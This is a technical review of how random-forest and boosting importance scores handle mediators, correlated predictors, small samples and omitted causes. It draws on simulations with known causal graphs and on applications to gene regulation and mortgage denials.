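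In a larger example, Louppe and colleagues predict which digit appears on a seven-segment display, like a pocket calculator's, from which segments are lit. With ten equally likely digits, the segments' importance scores add up to log₂ 10 = 3.321 bits. The upper-left and lower-left segments are the most informative on their own, so only these two appear at the root when K = 7. Between K = 1 and K = 7, the lower-left segment's score rises from 0.658 to 0.835 and the upper-left segment's from 0.583 to 0.799. The middle segment's score falls from 0.543 to 0.412, moving it from third place to fourth, because at K = 7 it reflects only what the segment adds after the tree has split on one of the two leading segments.

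### Strong and weak relevance

Some variables are more prone to masking than others. A predictor is *strongly relevant* if it carries information about the outcome that the other predictors together do not, and *weakly relevant* if it is informative only when some of the others are left out. In the coin-flip system, M and W are strongly relevant and X is weakly relevant. If every combination of predictor values can occur, the strongly relevant variables are exactly the outcome's Markov boundary among the predictors, so they can include effects of the outcome as well as its direct causes.

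Sutera and colleagues report that with fully grown trees and unlimited data, a strongly relevant variable always scores above zero, whatever the value of K. W still scores 0.021 bits at K = 3 because neither M nor X provides that information. This guarantee helps find candidates, but it doesn't set a minimum score, and strongly relevant variables may not rank above weakly relevant ones.

The order can go badly wrong when X has three mediators instead of one. Suppose X is a fair coin flip, each of M₁, M₂ and M₃ independently agrees with it 90% of the time, and the probability that Y = 1 is 0.05 + 0.3 × (M₁ + M₂ + M₃). X has no arrow to Y and adds no information about Y once all three mediators are known. But X alone provides 0.416 bits of information about Y, compared with 0.370 for a single mediator, because each mediator reveals less about the other two than X does.

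When every variable is a candidate at every node, all trees split on X first. X scores 0.416 bits, and the mediators share the remaining 0.123, about 0.041 each. X is fully mediated, yet it scores about ten times as high as each direct cause. In the simpler chain, the same setting gave X a score of zero. Background variables such as age often affect many other predictors, so this pattern is at least as plausible in real data as the single chain.

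A weakly relevant variable isn't necessarily upstream of the direct cause. If the column for the direct cause, M, were duplicated, M would become weakly relevant because each copy could replace the other, but it would still be the direct cause. A variable with no causal role can also be weakly relevant because it is correlated with real causes. In one simulation in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), such noise variables received the highest impurity importance.

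Duplicates also change the scores of other variables. Louppe derives the exact effect at K = 1. A second copy lowers the score of the original, and the scores of other variables rise or fall depending on how they interact with it. If the coin-flip table records the background variable X twice, each copy scores 0.107, M drops from 0.376 to 0.322, and X's combined share of the credit rises from 29% to 39%. But a reader who looks at single columns would think that X had become less important. In the digit example, adding five or more copies of the best segment takes its score from the highest to the lowest.

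Conditional importance measures are meant to avoid dividing credit by counting only what a variable adds to all the others. The K = 1 score averages that amount with what the variable adds to every smaller set of them, so it can't separate the two contributions.

### Small samples

Real trees estimate information from the cases in a node, and there may be few of them. For a predictor with a categories and an outcome with b categories that are actually independent, the estimated mutual information in a node of N cases averages about

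(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 100 cases and a binary outcome, a useless binary predictor appears to supply 0.007 bits of information about the outcome, and a useless predictor with 20 categories appears to supply 0.137 bits. By comparison, W does affect Y but adds only 0.021 bits once M is known. A region variable with many categories can therefore look important even if it has no direct or mediated path to the outcome.

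Louppe simulates 120 cases with five predictors unrelated to a binary outcome. The true importance scores are all zero, but fully grown trees can memorize the outcomes, so the estimated scores add up to the outcome's full entropy of 1 bit. The continuous predictor and the one with 20 categories score nearly three times as high as the binary one. One explanation for this bias is that variables with more possible cut points are more likely to give the best split by chance. Louppe argues that the bias comes mainly from overestimating the information these variables provide, because it also appears at K = 1, when each split considers only one randomly chosen variable. Choosing the best of several variables at each split increases the bias.

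More data shrinks the spurious gains from splitting on unrelated predictors, but it doesn't remove the bias toward continuous ones. *Just add noise* (2026) proves that when a table mixes continuous and discrete predictors and none of them is related to the outcome, the probability that the root split uses a continuous predictor approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Louppe's remedy is to stop the trees early, before the nodes become small. When he made the binary predictor mildly informative and allowed each random tree a single split, its score was nearly six times that of the others. In deeper trees, noise overwhelmed this signal. But stopping early also changes how credit is divided between direct and upstream causes. Scores from random trees limited to q levels include only the terms of the formula in which fewer than q variables are known. With one level, the coin-flip scores are 0.177 for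 M, 0.107 for X and 0.002 for W. X's share of the total rises from 29% to 37% because the trees are too shallow for M to screen off X.

Choosing K = 1 for its simpler theory also has a practical drawback. Fully random trees make many splits on useless variables, which divides the sample into small nodes before the trees reach the informative ones. Louppe and colleagues therefore consider K > 1 a sound choice for limited data, even though it may bias the scores.

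### Binary splits and continuous variables

Standard software splits a variable in two rather than creating a branch for every value. It may split the same variable again further down, so a single split may not use all the information the variable carries about the outcome. Louppe gives an example with two predictors that each determine the outcome. One takes three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 unless the value is 0. The other is a copy of the outcome. With one branch per value, both score 0.459 at K = 1. With random binary cuts, the three-valued predictor falls to about 0.38 and the binary copy rises to about 0.54, because some cuts on the three-valued predictor fall in the wrong place and leave uncertainty that the copy can then resolve. In this case the difference disappears if the trees search for the best cut, as ordinary random forests do.

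The same mechanism matters for mediators. Suppose M has four levels, 0 to 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when X = 1 and the same probabilities in reverse order when X = 0. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.05 + 0.3M, so X adds no information once M is known exactly. But in the branch where M is at least 2, Y equals 1 in 82% of cases with X = 1 and 75% of cases with X = 0, because X still helps predict whether M is 2 or 3. If M is not among the candidates at the next node, X can receive credit below a split on its own mediator. A continuous mediator may need many splits before X stops helping, and a tree with limited data may run out of cases first.

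No formula comparable to the K = 1 result covers this situation. Louppe and colleagues list binary splits, continuous variables and finite samples as open problems, and Louppe describes his later work on these biases as exploratory. Scornet's results cover continuous predictors, but each score has a clean interpretation only when the predictors are independent, and a mediator depends on its cause.

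### Boosting

Each boosted tree fits the errors left by earlier trees, so its splits depend on which variables those trees used. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this favors whichever of several correlated variables the model uses first, because that variable continues to fit the remaining errors slightly better than the others do. They tested this with a group of five equally important predictors whose pairwise correlation was 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top variable's share of the group's importance kept growing. The share stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same number of trees in total.

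In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive a formula for the size of this imbalance. If importance is proportional to the number of splits and the correlated variables are otherwise interchangeable, the first variable's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times another's, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9, that is about 5.3 times. They found that a smaller factor fits real boosted models better, since each tree captures only part of the signal. For random forests, they argue informally that the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

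This formula doesn't apply to a direct cause and its upstream cause because they are not interchangeable. One example is boosting on the coin-flip system with squared error, one split per tree and no scaling down of the predictions. If M is available to every tree, the first tree splits on M and leaves nothing for X to explain, so M receives 0.160 units of variance and X receives zero.

Now suppose each tree can use only some of the columns, a common setting, and the draws happen to alternate between X and M, starting with X. The first tree uses X, for a gain of 0.102. The second uses M to explain some of the remaining errors, but the gain is only 0.021. The third uses X again to undo part of the first tree's prediction, and this correction adds to X's gain. Over the later trees, the contributions of X cancel out, and the final model predicts from M alone, exactly as before. But the total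 gain still ranks X well ahead of M, at 0.125 to 0.035.

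## What have simulations with a known causal graph found?

In a simulation, the researcher generates data from a chosen causal graph, fits a model with ordinary software and compares the resulting variable ranking with the graph. The results largely agree with the calculations for the coin-flip system. Random forests have assigned most of the importance to a consequence of the outcome, to a variable on a side branch, or to a distant cause while giving little to a direct one. Fully mediated causes received substantial importance in some studies and almost none in others, depending on the score, the model and the other variables included. The most detailed tests of forests date from 2021 to 2023. Studies from 2025 and 2026 add nonlinear equations, hidden confounding and more kinds of score, but few of them fit forests to data from graphs with mediators.

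### One graph, four sets of predictors

The simulation in which Vowels found that a forest credited almost nothing but a consequence of the outcome had further steps. Vowels removed predictors one after another and recorded how the scores changed. The data come from nine linear equations with normally distributed noise:

| Variable | Equation | Standard deviation of the noise | Relation to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
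| C | noise only | 1.0 | acts through X and D |
| A | noise only | 0.8 | acts through K, and through X and D |
| K | A + noise | 0.1 | direct cause |
| X | C − 2A + noise | 0.2 | acts through D |
| D | −2X + noise | 0.5 | direct cause |
| Y | 2K − D + noise | 0.2 | the outcome |
| F | 3X + noise | 0.8 | no effect on Y |
| G | D + noise | 0.5 | no effect on Y |
| H | 0.5Y + noise | 0.1 | consequence of Y |

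(K in this table is a variable, not the number of candidates per split, which is written out in words for the rest of this example.) Raising X by 1 lowers D by 2, and each unit of D lowers Y by 1, so X has a total effect of 2. Even the weakest of the eight predictors has a correlation of 0.59 in absolute value, so a method that selects strongly associated variables would not be expected to exclude any of them.

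Vowels used 60% of the 10,000 cases for training and fitted a linear regression, a random forest with the default settings of the scikit-learn software, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The scores were the regression coefficients, the forest's impurity importance, and mean absolute SHAP values for the forest and the network. As a check, Vowels also ran everything on a simpler system with eight independent causes of equal strength. There, every method rated the eight about equally. The larger graph gave these leading variables:

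| Predictors removed | Linear regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | K, H, then D | K, D and H | H, almost alone |
| H | K and D | K and D | C and D |
| H and D | X and G | X and G | G |
| H, D and G | X and K | X and K | no clear pattern |

Removing H should have helped the forest identify the two direct causes, K and D, since they now predict Y better than any other pair. The regression and the network both identified them. The forest assigned high importance to D and to C, which is three arrows away from Y, but little to K.

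Removing D as well makes X a direct cause relative to the variables that remain. X now had importance in the regression and the network, as did G, which still carries information about D. In the forest, almost all the impurity importance went to G, which also ranked first by SHAP values. G has no effect on Y, but its correlation with Y is 0.93 in absolute value, slightly stronger than X's 0.92. A regression forest in scikit-learn considers every predictor at every split by default, so a small difference like this is enough to hide the importance of the less correlated predictor.

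When G is also removed, the table has no variables on the path between X and Y, so the regression coefficient for X estimates its total effect. The network's results were similar. Vowels describes the forest's scores as "somewhat unpredictable" at this step and "completely unpredictable" when only H is missing. The regression and the network behaved as someone who knew the graph would expect, but Vowels points out that this doesn't help an analyst who lacks the graph.

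### Why the forest preferred a distant cause

Vowels doesn't explain why the forest selected C over K. The equations suggest a reason, but Vowels didn't do this calculation, and confirming it would require looking at the splits in the fitted trees.

K and Y are associated in two ways, with opposite signs. K's own effect on Y contributes 2 × Var(K) = 1.30 to their covariance. A raises both K and D, and D lowers Y, which contributes −2.56. The covariance is therefore −1.26 and the correlation is −0.59, even though raising K raises Y.

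C, by contrast, is associated with Y in two ways, and both are positive, so they add up. First, C raises Y through X and D. Second, among cases with similar values of D, which also have similar values of X, a high C usually comes with a high A, because X is C − 2A plus a little noise. A high A means a high K, which raises Y.

Without H, the best first split is on D. What the tree does next depends on the correlations with Y inside the branches, which follow from the equations:

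| Cases considered | K | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | −0.59 | 0.75 | −0.94 |
| either half of D's range, split at the median | −0.19 | 0.73 | −0.85 |
| the highest or lowest quarter of D | 0.00 | 0.74 | −0.80 |
| either middle quarter of D | 0.70 | 0.84 | −0.46 |
| D fixed exactly | 0.98 | 0.89 | – |

In the outer quarters, K's two associations cancel completely, while C stays above 0.7 throughout. K overtakes C only when the spread of D within a branch has shrunk to about 12% of its overall spread. By then the tree has had many chances to split on C, and those splits leave little for K to explain. D and C account for 97.5% of the variance of Y, compared with 99.4% for D and K, so a tree that has used D and C fully can gain only about 2% from K.

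If this is right, the forest's ranking was predictable, but only to someone who knew the coefficients and noise levels as well as the graph. An analyst with real data usually knows none of these, so the warning still applies in practice. The example also goes beyond the earlier cases of masking, where a variable lost credit to a near-copy of itself, because K and C are statistically independent. An analyst who checked the predictors for correlations would find none between these two.

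### Spillover between correlated predictors

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, studied the narrower problem of whether a model attributes an effect to the right predictor when two predictors are strongly correlated and only one affects the outcome. They generated five normally distributed predictors and set the outcome Y = X₁ + X₃ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. X₂ had no effect on Y but had a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. They ran the simulation 500 times, with 1,000 cases in each data set.

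They didn't use an importance score. They measured the average slope of the fitted function f in each predictor:

average slope for Xⱼ = (1/n) × Σ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ, summed over the n cases

In practice this means changing one predictor slightly in every case, recording how much the prediction changes per unit, and averaging. The correct answers are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. The result is a slope with a sign and a unit, so it can be compared directly with a regression coefficient. An importance score instead combines the size of an effect with how much the variable varies, which Pichler and Hartig compare to dividing up variance.

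Ordinary linear regression got both slopes right, as theory guarantees for linear data. The others differed in how much of X₁'s effect ended up with X₂, which is the error called spillover:

- The random forest had the most, because X₂ takes X₁'s place at splits where X₁ is not a candidate.
- The elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, came next. Part of the penalty grows with the square of each coefficient, so two coefficients of 0.5 cost half as much as one coefficient of 1. Dividing the effect between two near-copies is therefore cheaper.
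- Boosted trees had light spillover.
- A neural network without any penalty had almost none.

The last result depended on how the network was trained. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised spillover to about the level of the forest and the elastic net. At a correlation of 0.99, even the network without dropout no longer separated the two predictors as well as linear regression did.

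Pichler and Hartig had expected boosting to make a different error, which they call greediness, in which the model attributes a weaker predictor's effect to a stronger predictor correlated with it. The modern boosting software they used didn't show this error, but single regression trees did, especially shallow ones. In another simulation, where both correlated predictors affected Y, the trees underestimated the weaker effect more than the stronger one.

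They then boosted simple linear models to see where greediness comes from. In the first rounds, the stronger predictor got a slope of about 1.5 and the weaker one got zero. Later rounds added small negative slopes for the stronger predictor and small positive slopes for the weaker one, until both totals were correct. The boosted coin-flip example corrected itself in the same way, but its total gain still favored the predictor that was ahead early. A model can therefore have accurate slopes and still produce a misleading importance ranking.

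The number of candidates per split, K, also affected the estimates. In a separate search, Pichler and Hartig tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each type of model on data with 100 weakly correlated predictors and only 50 to 2,000 cases. Forests with a larger K, and with larger minimum node sizes, had less bias in the estimated effects. The result for K fits the explanation for spillover, since a larger K leaves the real cause out of the candidates at fewer splits. But the best K for estimating effects differed from the best K for prediction. Analysts can tune only for prediction, because they don't know the true effects. In these simulations, doing so made the effect estimates only modestly worse overall.

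A larger K works for Pichler and Hartig's pair because X₁ is both the real cause and the better single predictor. But it doesn't always work. In the calculation with three mediators, considering every variable at every node gave the upstream cause about ten times the score of each direct cause.

*Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* reports the same problem for importance scores themselves. In this 2025 paper's simulation, X₃ and X₄ are the relevant predictors, and X₁, X₂ and X₅ are strongly correlated with them. A linear model gave X₁, X₂ and X₅ coefficients near zero. But for a random forest, permutation importance assigned importance to all three, and so did SAGE, a Shapley method that divides a model's accuracy among its predictors.

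Whether spillover counts as an error depends on the causal question. Pichler and Hartig describe their correlated pair as a mediator scenario, but they simulated only a correlation, without an arrow in either direction. If X₂ acts on X₁, then X₂ is a fully mediated cause, and its total effect on Y would be 0.9 because both predictors have a variance of 1. A slope of zero for X₂ is then correct as a direct effect but wrong as a total effect. If X₁ acts on X₂ instead, zero is correct for both. The simulated data are the same in the two cases, as they were for the chain and the fork.

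### Chains with every mediator measured

Raskutti and colleagues simulated full mediation in one of their ten designs. It contains two separate chains of three variables each. The first variable in a chain is random, each later one is the one before it plus noise, and only the last one in each chain enters the equation for Y. Another 12 columns are pure noise. They generated seven data sets at each of three sample sizes, from 50 to 5,000 cases, and compared how much of the total importance each method gave to variables that should receive none.

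If importance scores should reflect only what the best predictor needs, the first two variables in each chain should score zero. SAGE did worst by this standard, as expected of a Shapley method. Simple correlation also gave the whole chain high scores. Impurity importance gave the upstream variables low scores, much as a leave-one-out score would. If the scores should instead reflect total effects, SAGE and correlation do better than impurity importance, because they correctly give the upstream variables credit.

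The result for impurity importance may not extend to all forests, because it comes from a single CART tree, which considers every predictor at every split. The last variable in a chain then masks the others, as M masked X at K = 3. A forest with a small K would split on the upstream variables more often. The permutation scores are even less informative about forests, because Raskutti and colleagues calculated them from the true formula for Y. That formula contains only the last variable of each chain, so shuffling an earlier one could not change the predictions.

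*Causal SHAP*, a 2025 paper, applies a different standard to its synthetic data on cardiovascular risk, where body-mass index is a direct cause and diet and sleep are indirect causes. By that standard, a good method should score diet and sleep lower than body-mass index but above zero. This suits the example but isn't a general rule, because an indirect cause can have the larger total effect, as poor sleep did in the sick-leave example when it was the upstream cause.

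In *Causal Relationships in Observational Data*, Biazoli (2022) trained XGBoost on 10,000 cases, once with all predictors and once without the predictor under test, and compared the errors on 5,000 new cases. Biazoli inferred a causal link if the errors were significantly larger without the predictor.

In a chain where each step has a strength of 0.3, the test detected the mediator but not the upstream cause (p = 0.69), which is correct for direct effects. When Biazoli removed the mediator from the table, XGBoost still did not detect the upstream cause (p = 0.28), but linear regression gave it a slope of 0.093. Biazoli calls this slope spurious, but it nearly matches the upstream cause's total effect on the outcome, which is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With the mediator out of the table, the upstream cause counts as a direct cause.

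Biazoli ran the same comparison on a fork. With the common cause removed, the remaining variable had a regression slope of 0.175 despite having no effect on the outcome, and the XGBoost test was again not significant (p = 0.12). The test therefore gave the same result for a real cause in the chain and a non-cause in the fork, probably because its sensitivity was low. The regression on the remaining predictors explained only about 1% of the outcome's variance in the chain and 4% in the fork, and 100 rounds of fairly deep trees can fit enough noise to obscure such a weak signal.

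In a third design, the test also flagged a consequence of the outcome as a cause. Biazoli developed the test for studies that follow people over time. In those studies every predictor comes before the outcome, so this error could not occur.

### When a cause is missing from the table

Real data sets rarely contain every cause. *The Impact of Variable Omission on Variable Importance Measures* (Finch, 2021) tested how omitting one predictor changes the importance scores of the others. The outcome depended on five predictors. X₄ had a coefficient of 0.2 and X₅ a coefficient of 0.7. X₃, the variable Finch later removed, had a coefficient of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. It interacted with X₄, and the correlation between the two was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8. Finch fitted single CART trees, random forests and boosted trees to 1,000 data sets for every combination of settings, and each data set had 100 to 1,000 cases.

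| Share of total importance | X₃ in the table | X₃ removed |
|---|---|---|
| X₄ | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| X₅ | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.25 |

Some increase is automatic, because the shares must add up to 1 and there are now fewer variables. But X₄ also overtook X₅, which the automatic increase can't explain because it would raise all the scores in proportion. The shift was larger when X₃ had a stronger effect or a closer correlation with X₄.

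The main effects explain much of this. When X₃ is missing, the apparent slope of X₄ becomes its own coefficient plus the correlation between the two times the coefficient of X₃. In the strongest setting that is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4, twice the coefficient of X₅. In the weakest setting it is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. But Finch reports that X₄ came out ahead in every condition, which the main effects alone can't explain. The interactions may also contribute, but the study doesn't separate their influence from that of the main effects.

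Such a transfer of importance can be legitimate when a cause is mediated. If X₃ had mediated the effect of X₄ on Y, removing X₃ would have shifted importance to a variable that does have a larger total effect. In Finch's simulation, X₃ and X₄ are only correlated, so the ranking changes even though neither variable's effect does.

Hidden confounding can prevent a forest's importance scores from separating real causes from spurious predictors. The 2025 paper *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* simulates many predictors, four of which are direct causes, and unmeasured variables that influence both the predictors and the outcome. The paper compares importance scores for one run. In that run, an ordinary forest ranked the four real causes among the many spurious predictors. It spread the predicted effect over the spurious ones and estimated a nearly flat curve for each real cause. The paper's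 modified forest, which filters out much of the hidden confounding before choosing splits, ranked most of the causes higher.

### Predicting what happens after a change

Assigning some importance to the wrong variable does no harm if the model only has to predict new cases of the same kind, but its predictions can be wrong when someone changes one of the variables, because the correlations the model relied on may then disappear.

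Pichler and Hartig simulated a study of lung cancer in which the predictors were smoking, diet and lung volume. Unmeasured financial hardship influenced both smoking and diet. Lung volume was a collider, so including it distorted the estimated effect of smoking. They trained forests, boosted trees and neural networks on observational data, once with all three predictors and once without lung volume. They then tested the models on a second observational study and on a simulated trial that removed the influence of hardship and lung volume.

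The models with all three predictors were slightly more accurate than the restricted models in the second observational study, but less accurate in the trial. The restricted forest still mixed up the effects of smoking and diet, so it did worse in the trial than the restricted versions of boosting and the network. Among the models with all three predictors, the forest had the lowest error in the trial. Pichler and Hartig attribute this to luck, because the forest's spillover happened to offset part of the distortion from lung volume.

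Zapata Gonzalez (2026) reports a newer test, with nonlinear equations and carefully tuned models, in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*. The simulated data describe 8,000 production batches in a factory, and the outcome is energy use. In the SHAP ranking for XGBoost, batch size came first, productivity second and number of workers third. In the simulation, the number of workers has no effect on energy use, but the two are associated because batch size affects both.

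Zapata Gonzalez then asked what energy use would be if every batch size were 300. The ordinary model received the new size with all other columns unchanged. The alternative used the true causal graph. It fitted one XGBoost model for each variable that has causes, using only those causes as inputs, and passed every change on to the variables downstream.

| XGBoost model | Error on new batches | Error after setting batch size to 300 |
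|---|---|---|
| all predictors | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| following the causal graph | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The two models are almost equally accurate on new batches, so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. But the advantage comes from being given the correct graph, and Zapata Gonzalez didn't test what happens with a wrong one. The advantage was also much smaller on four benchmark data sets, and neither kind of model was of much use there. The median error after an intervention was 104% for the XGBoost models that followed the graph and 112% for the ordinary ones.

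### Conditions that remain untested

Vowels's results come from one data set for one graph. Drawing new data from the same equations would probably change little, since 10,000 cases are enough to estimate the correlations closely, but different equations could change the results a great deal. G came ahead of X by 0.01 in correlation, and somewhat more noise in G would have put X first. It is therefore unknown how often a forest ranks a side branch above a cause, and finding out would require simulating many graphs. Martin and Haufe sampled 3,000 random systems with eight predictors each to study how the apparent importance of one variable changes when the analysis takes another into account. But they used linear equations and linear models, so their results don't describe how trees choose splits.

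The linear equations in Vowels's study also favor regression over the forest, because the regression had exactly the right form for the data, whereas a forest must approximate each straight line with many small steps. If effects had thresholds or interactions, the regression could fail and the forest might do better. Vowels lists other structures and categorical outcomes as future work. The factory simulation has nonlinear equations, but it also uses a single graph, and its SHAP ranking covers only XGBoost.

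The largest gap in these simulations is the effect of default settings. The coin-flip scores depended heavily on the number of candidate predictors per split, but none of these simulations both varies that number on a graph with measured mediators and reports the forest's importance scores. Vowels's software considered all eight predictors at each split. The default in ranger, a widely used R package for forests, is the square root of the number of predictors, rounded down, which would have been two. D, C and G would then each have been unavailable at most splits, and K and X would have had more chances to be chosen and gain importance. Two analysts with the same data could report different leading causes because they used different software.

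Background variables such as age, which influence many other predictors at once, have received even less attention. Each chain in Raskutti and colleagues' design has only one route to the outcome. In Vowels's graph, A has two routes with opposite effects, raising Y by 2 through K and lowering it by 4 through X and D. These simulations don't include a background variable whose effects are all in the same direction, which is the case where the three-mediator calculation predicts the most inflated score.

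## What happens in real data where the causal order is partly known?

Nobody knows the whole causal graph behind real data, but outside knowledge often supplies part of the causal order. The settings below differ in how well researchers can check an importance ranking against the truth.

| Setting | What outside knowledge supplies | What can check the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation | which genes are able to regulate others | simulated copies of real networks, databases of confirmed links, laboratory experiments |
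| Mortgage decisions | the order: race, then finances, then decision | effect estimates that rest on assumptions |
| Health surveys | the place of a few variables, such as age | another model fitted to the same answers |

### Ranking regulators with a forest

Genes regulate one another through transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Each factor is itself encoded by a gene, so regulation often runs in chains. Researchers can measure the activity, or expression, of thousands of genes at once and try to work out which genes act directly on which others.

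Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods*, proposed a method called GENIE3, which treats this as a series of variable-importance problems:

1. Rescale the expression of every gene to a variance of 1.
2. Take one gene as the outcome and fit 1,000 trees that predict it from the other genes.
3. Use the impurity importance of gene A in that forest as the weight of an arrow from A to the outcome.
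4. Repeat this for every gene and merge the results into one ranking of all possible arrows.

The rescaling is needed because the importances in fully grown trees add up to roughly the outcome's variance. Without it, arrows into highly variable genes would rank too high.

GENIE3 assumes that a target gene's expression depends only on its direct regulators, plus noise. But indirect regulators and genes that the target gene regulates can also score well, because they can help predict its expression.

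The DREAM challenges test such methods on networks whose structure only the organisers know. GENIE3 won a DREAM4 challenge against eleven other entries, on five simulated networks of 100 genes. In the network where it did best, it ranked the true regulator first for about two thirds of the genes with a single regulator. For genes with three or more regulators, it had trouble finding even one.

GENIE3's results also depended on K, the number of candidates considered at each split. Considering every gene at every split raised its overall score on the simulated networks from 37.4 to 40.5, but on real data from the bacterium *E. coli*, setting K to the square root of the number of candidate regulators worked better. The larger K predicted expression in *E. coli* more accurately but ranked the regulators less well, so tuning for prediction error would have led to the wrong setting.

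GENIE3 also recovered some information about direction. For one-way links in the simulated networks, it ranked the wrong direction higher in 20% to 28% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is compatible with the chain and the fork being indistinguishable, because a large network contains many colliders, which do constrain direction. The shape of the network may also help. When GENIE3 predicts a gene with one regulator, that regulator can receive most of the total importance of 1, but when it predicts a regulator with ten targets, the total is divided among the ten. Huynh-Thu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the difference in importance could mislead in a network with a different shape.

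On the real *E. coli* data, GENIE3 produced a useful ranking only with outside knowledge of which genes could be causes. Huynh-Thu and colleagues used 907 expression profiles and checked the results against 3,433 experimentally confirmed links. When only known transcription factors could serve as predictors, GENIE3 roughly matched the best of four other methods. When all 1,471 genes in the confirmed network could serve as predictors, precision (the share of predicted links that are real) never exceeded 6%, only slightly better than guessing. Restricting the predictors to transcription factors shortens the search and removes many links that point from effect to cause. But a transcription factor that acts on a gene through another one remains a candidate predictor, so indirect links can still be mistaken for direct ones.

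### Shortcuts in chains

Suppose gene 1 affects gene 3 only by regulating gene 2, which regulates gene 3. A predicted arrow from gene 1 to gene 3 is then wrong, because gene 1 is a fully mediated cause and not a direct one. Marbach, Prill and colleagues call this the cascade error in *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference* (2010). They looked for it in the DREAM3 challenge, where 29 teams submitted 390 predictions for simulated networks of 10, 50 and 100 genes.

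Each team ranked the possible arrows by confidence. For the two larger sizes, Marbach, Prill and colleagues located every chain in the true network and noted where a team had ranked the shortcut. They compared the median position of the shortcuts with that of all absent arrows, using a significance threshold of 0.01 corrected for the number of comparisons. They did the same for other patterns of three genes and found three systematic errors:

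| Pattern | True arrows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 1 → 2 → 3 | the false arrow 1 → 3 ranks too high |
| Fan-out | 1 → 2 and 1 → 3 | a false arrow between 2 and 3 ranks too high |
| Fan-in | 2 → 1 and 3 → 1 | the true arrows rank too low |

The strength of each error varied by method. Overall accuracy was also poor, and 11 of the 29 teams did no better on average than random guessing.

The winning entry had one of the strongest cascade errors. It relied mainly on simulated knockouts, in which the experimenter disables one gene at a time, and predicted an arrow from A to B if disabling A significantly changed B. As Marbach and colleagues explain in the supporting information, this rule treats every change as direct, even if the effect passes through other genes. They found that an even simpler rule, which scores each arrow by how many standard deviations the target moves from its mean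 when the regulator is disabled, would have done about as well.

A knockout is an intervention, so it reveals a total effect, but a single knockout doesn't show whether A acts directly.

Pinna, Soranzo and de la Fuente (2010), in *From Knockouts to Networks*, start from similar knockout scores and then lower the rank of arrows that an indirect path could explain. This corrects the error in a pure chain, where gene 1 acts on gene 3 only through gene 2. But if gene 1 also acts on gene 3 directly, a pattern biologists call a feed-forward loop, lowering the rank of the arrow from 1 to 3 is a mistake.

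*Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues) reports the same trade-off among the 35 methods compared in DREAM5. Methods based on correlation or mutual information recovered feed-forward loops well but predicted more false direct links that skip a step in a chain. Bayesian networks and sparse regression, which keeps only a few predictors per gene, did better on chains and worse on loops. In causal terms, the first group tends to mistake full mediation for partial mediation, and the second tends to do the reverse.

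GENIE3 had one of the two best overall scores in DREAM5, but it belonged to neither group, so this comparison doesn't show which mistake it makes more often. DREAM3 took place before GENIE3 entered the challenges. The coin-flip calculations suggest that which mistake is more common would depend on K.

Even in this setting, the list of known causal links is incomplete. The *E. coli* standard in DREAM5 contained 2,066 well-supported links, and a correct prediction that nobody had yet confirmed counted as an error. Marbach, Costello and colleagues therefore tested 53 new predictions from the combined ranking of all the teams. They activated a transcription factor with a chemical and checked whether the predicted target responded in normal bacteria but not in bacteria without the factor. The experiments supported 23 of the 53 predictions, including 10 of 12 for one factor and none for another.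 A target that responds through an intermediate gene could also pass this test, and the researchers note that showing physical binding would require another experiment.

Some links are impossible to infer from the data with any method. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* found that, in a DREAM challenge with 100-gene networks, the data contained too little information to infer 56% to 86% of the true links that every prediction missed, depending on the network.

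GENIE3 is still in use. A 2026 review, *From binding to networks*, describes a wheat study in which GENIE3 predicted 79 targets for a transcription factor that controls aging in the plant. The researchers compared the predictions with gene activity in mutant plants. Like a knockout experiment, this comparison shows whether the factor affects a gene, but not whether the effect is direct.

### Race, finances and mortgage denials

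Mortgage lending has no database of confirmed effects, but part of the causal order is clear. An applicant's race can affect income, savings and debt, which come before the lender's decision. In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) used this order to compare a SHAP value with estimates of direct and indirect effects.

The data cover 89,465 applications for home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants. The mediators are debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score. On average, Black applicants had less favorable values on all four. The analysis also includes the neighborhood's median income and minority share.

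Rajamanickam trained a gradient-boosted classifier to predict denial from all these variables, including race, and separately estimated the effects on a sample of 30,000 applications:

| Quantity | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value for race | 0.8 | not reported |
| Direct effect of race | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| Total effect | 7.9 | not reported |

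Debt relative to income accounts for 2.4 points of the indirect effect, credit score for 1.6, income for 1.4 and the loan-to-value ratio for 0.7.

The SHAP value for race is small partly because the classifier also uses the applicants' finances. If a Black and a white applicant have otherwise identical records, only race can make their predictions differ. If the Black applicant has more debt, the predicted risk rises, and SHAP attributes the increase to debt, whatever caused the debt. The SHAP values for the financial variables therefore include race's indirect effect. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between predictors would attribute some of that effect to race.

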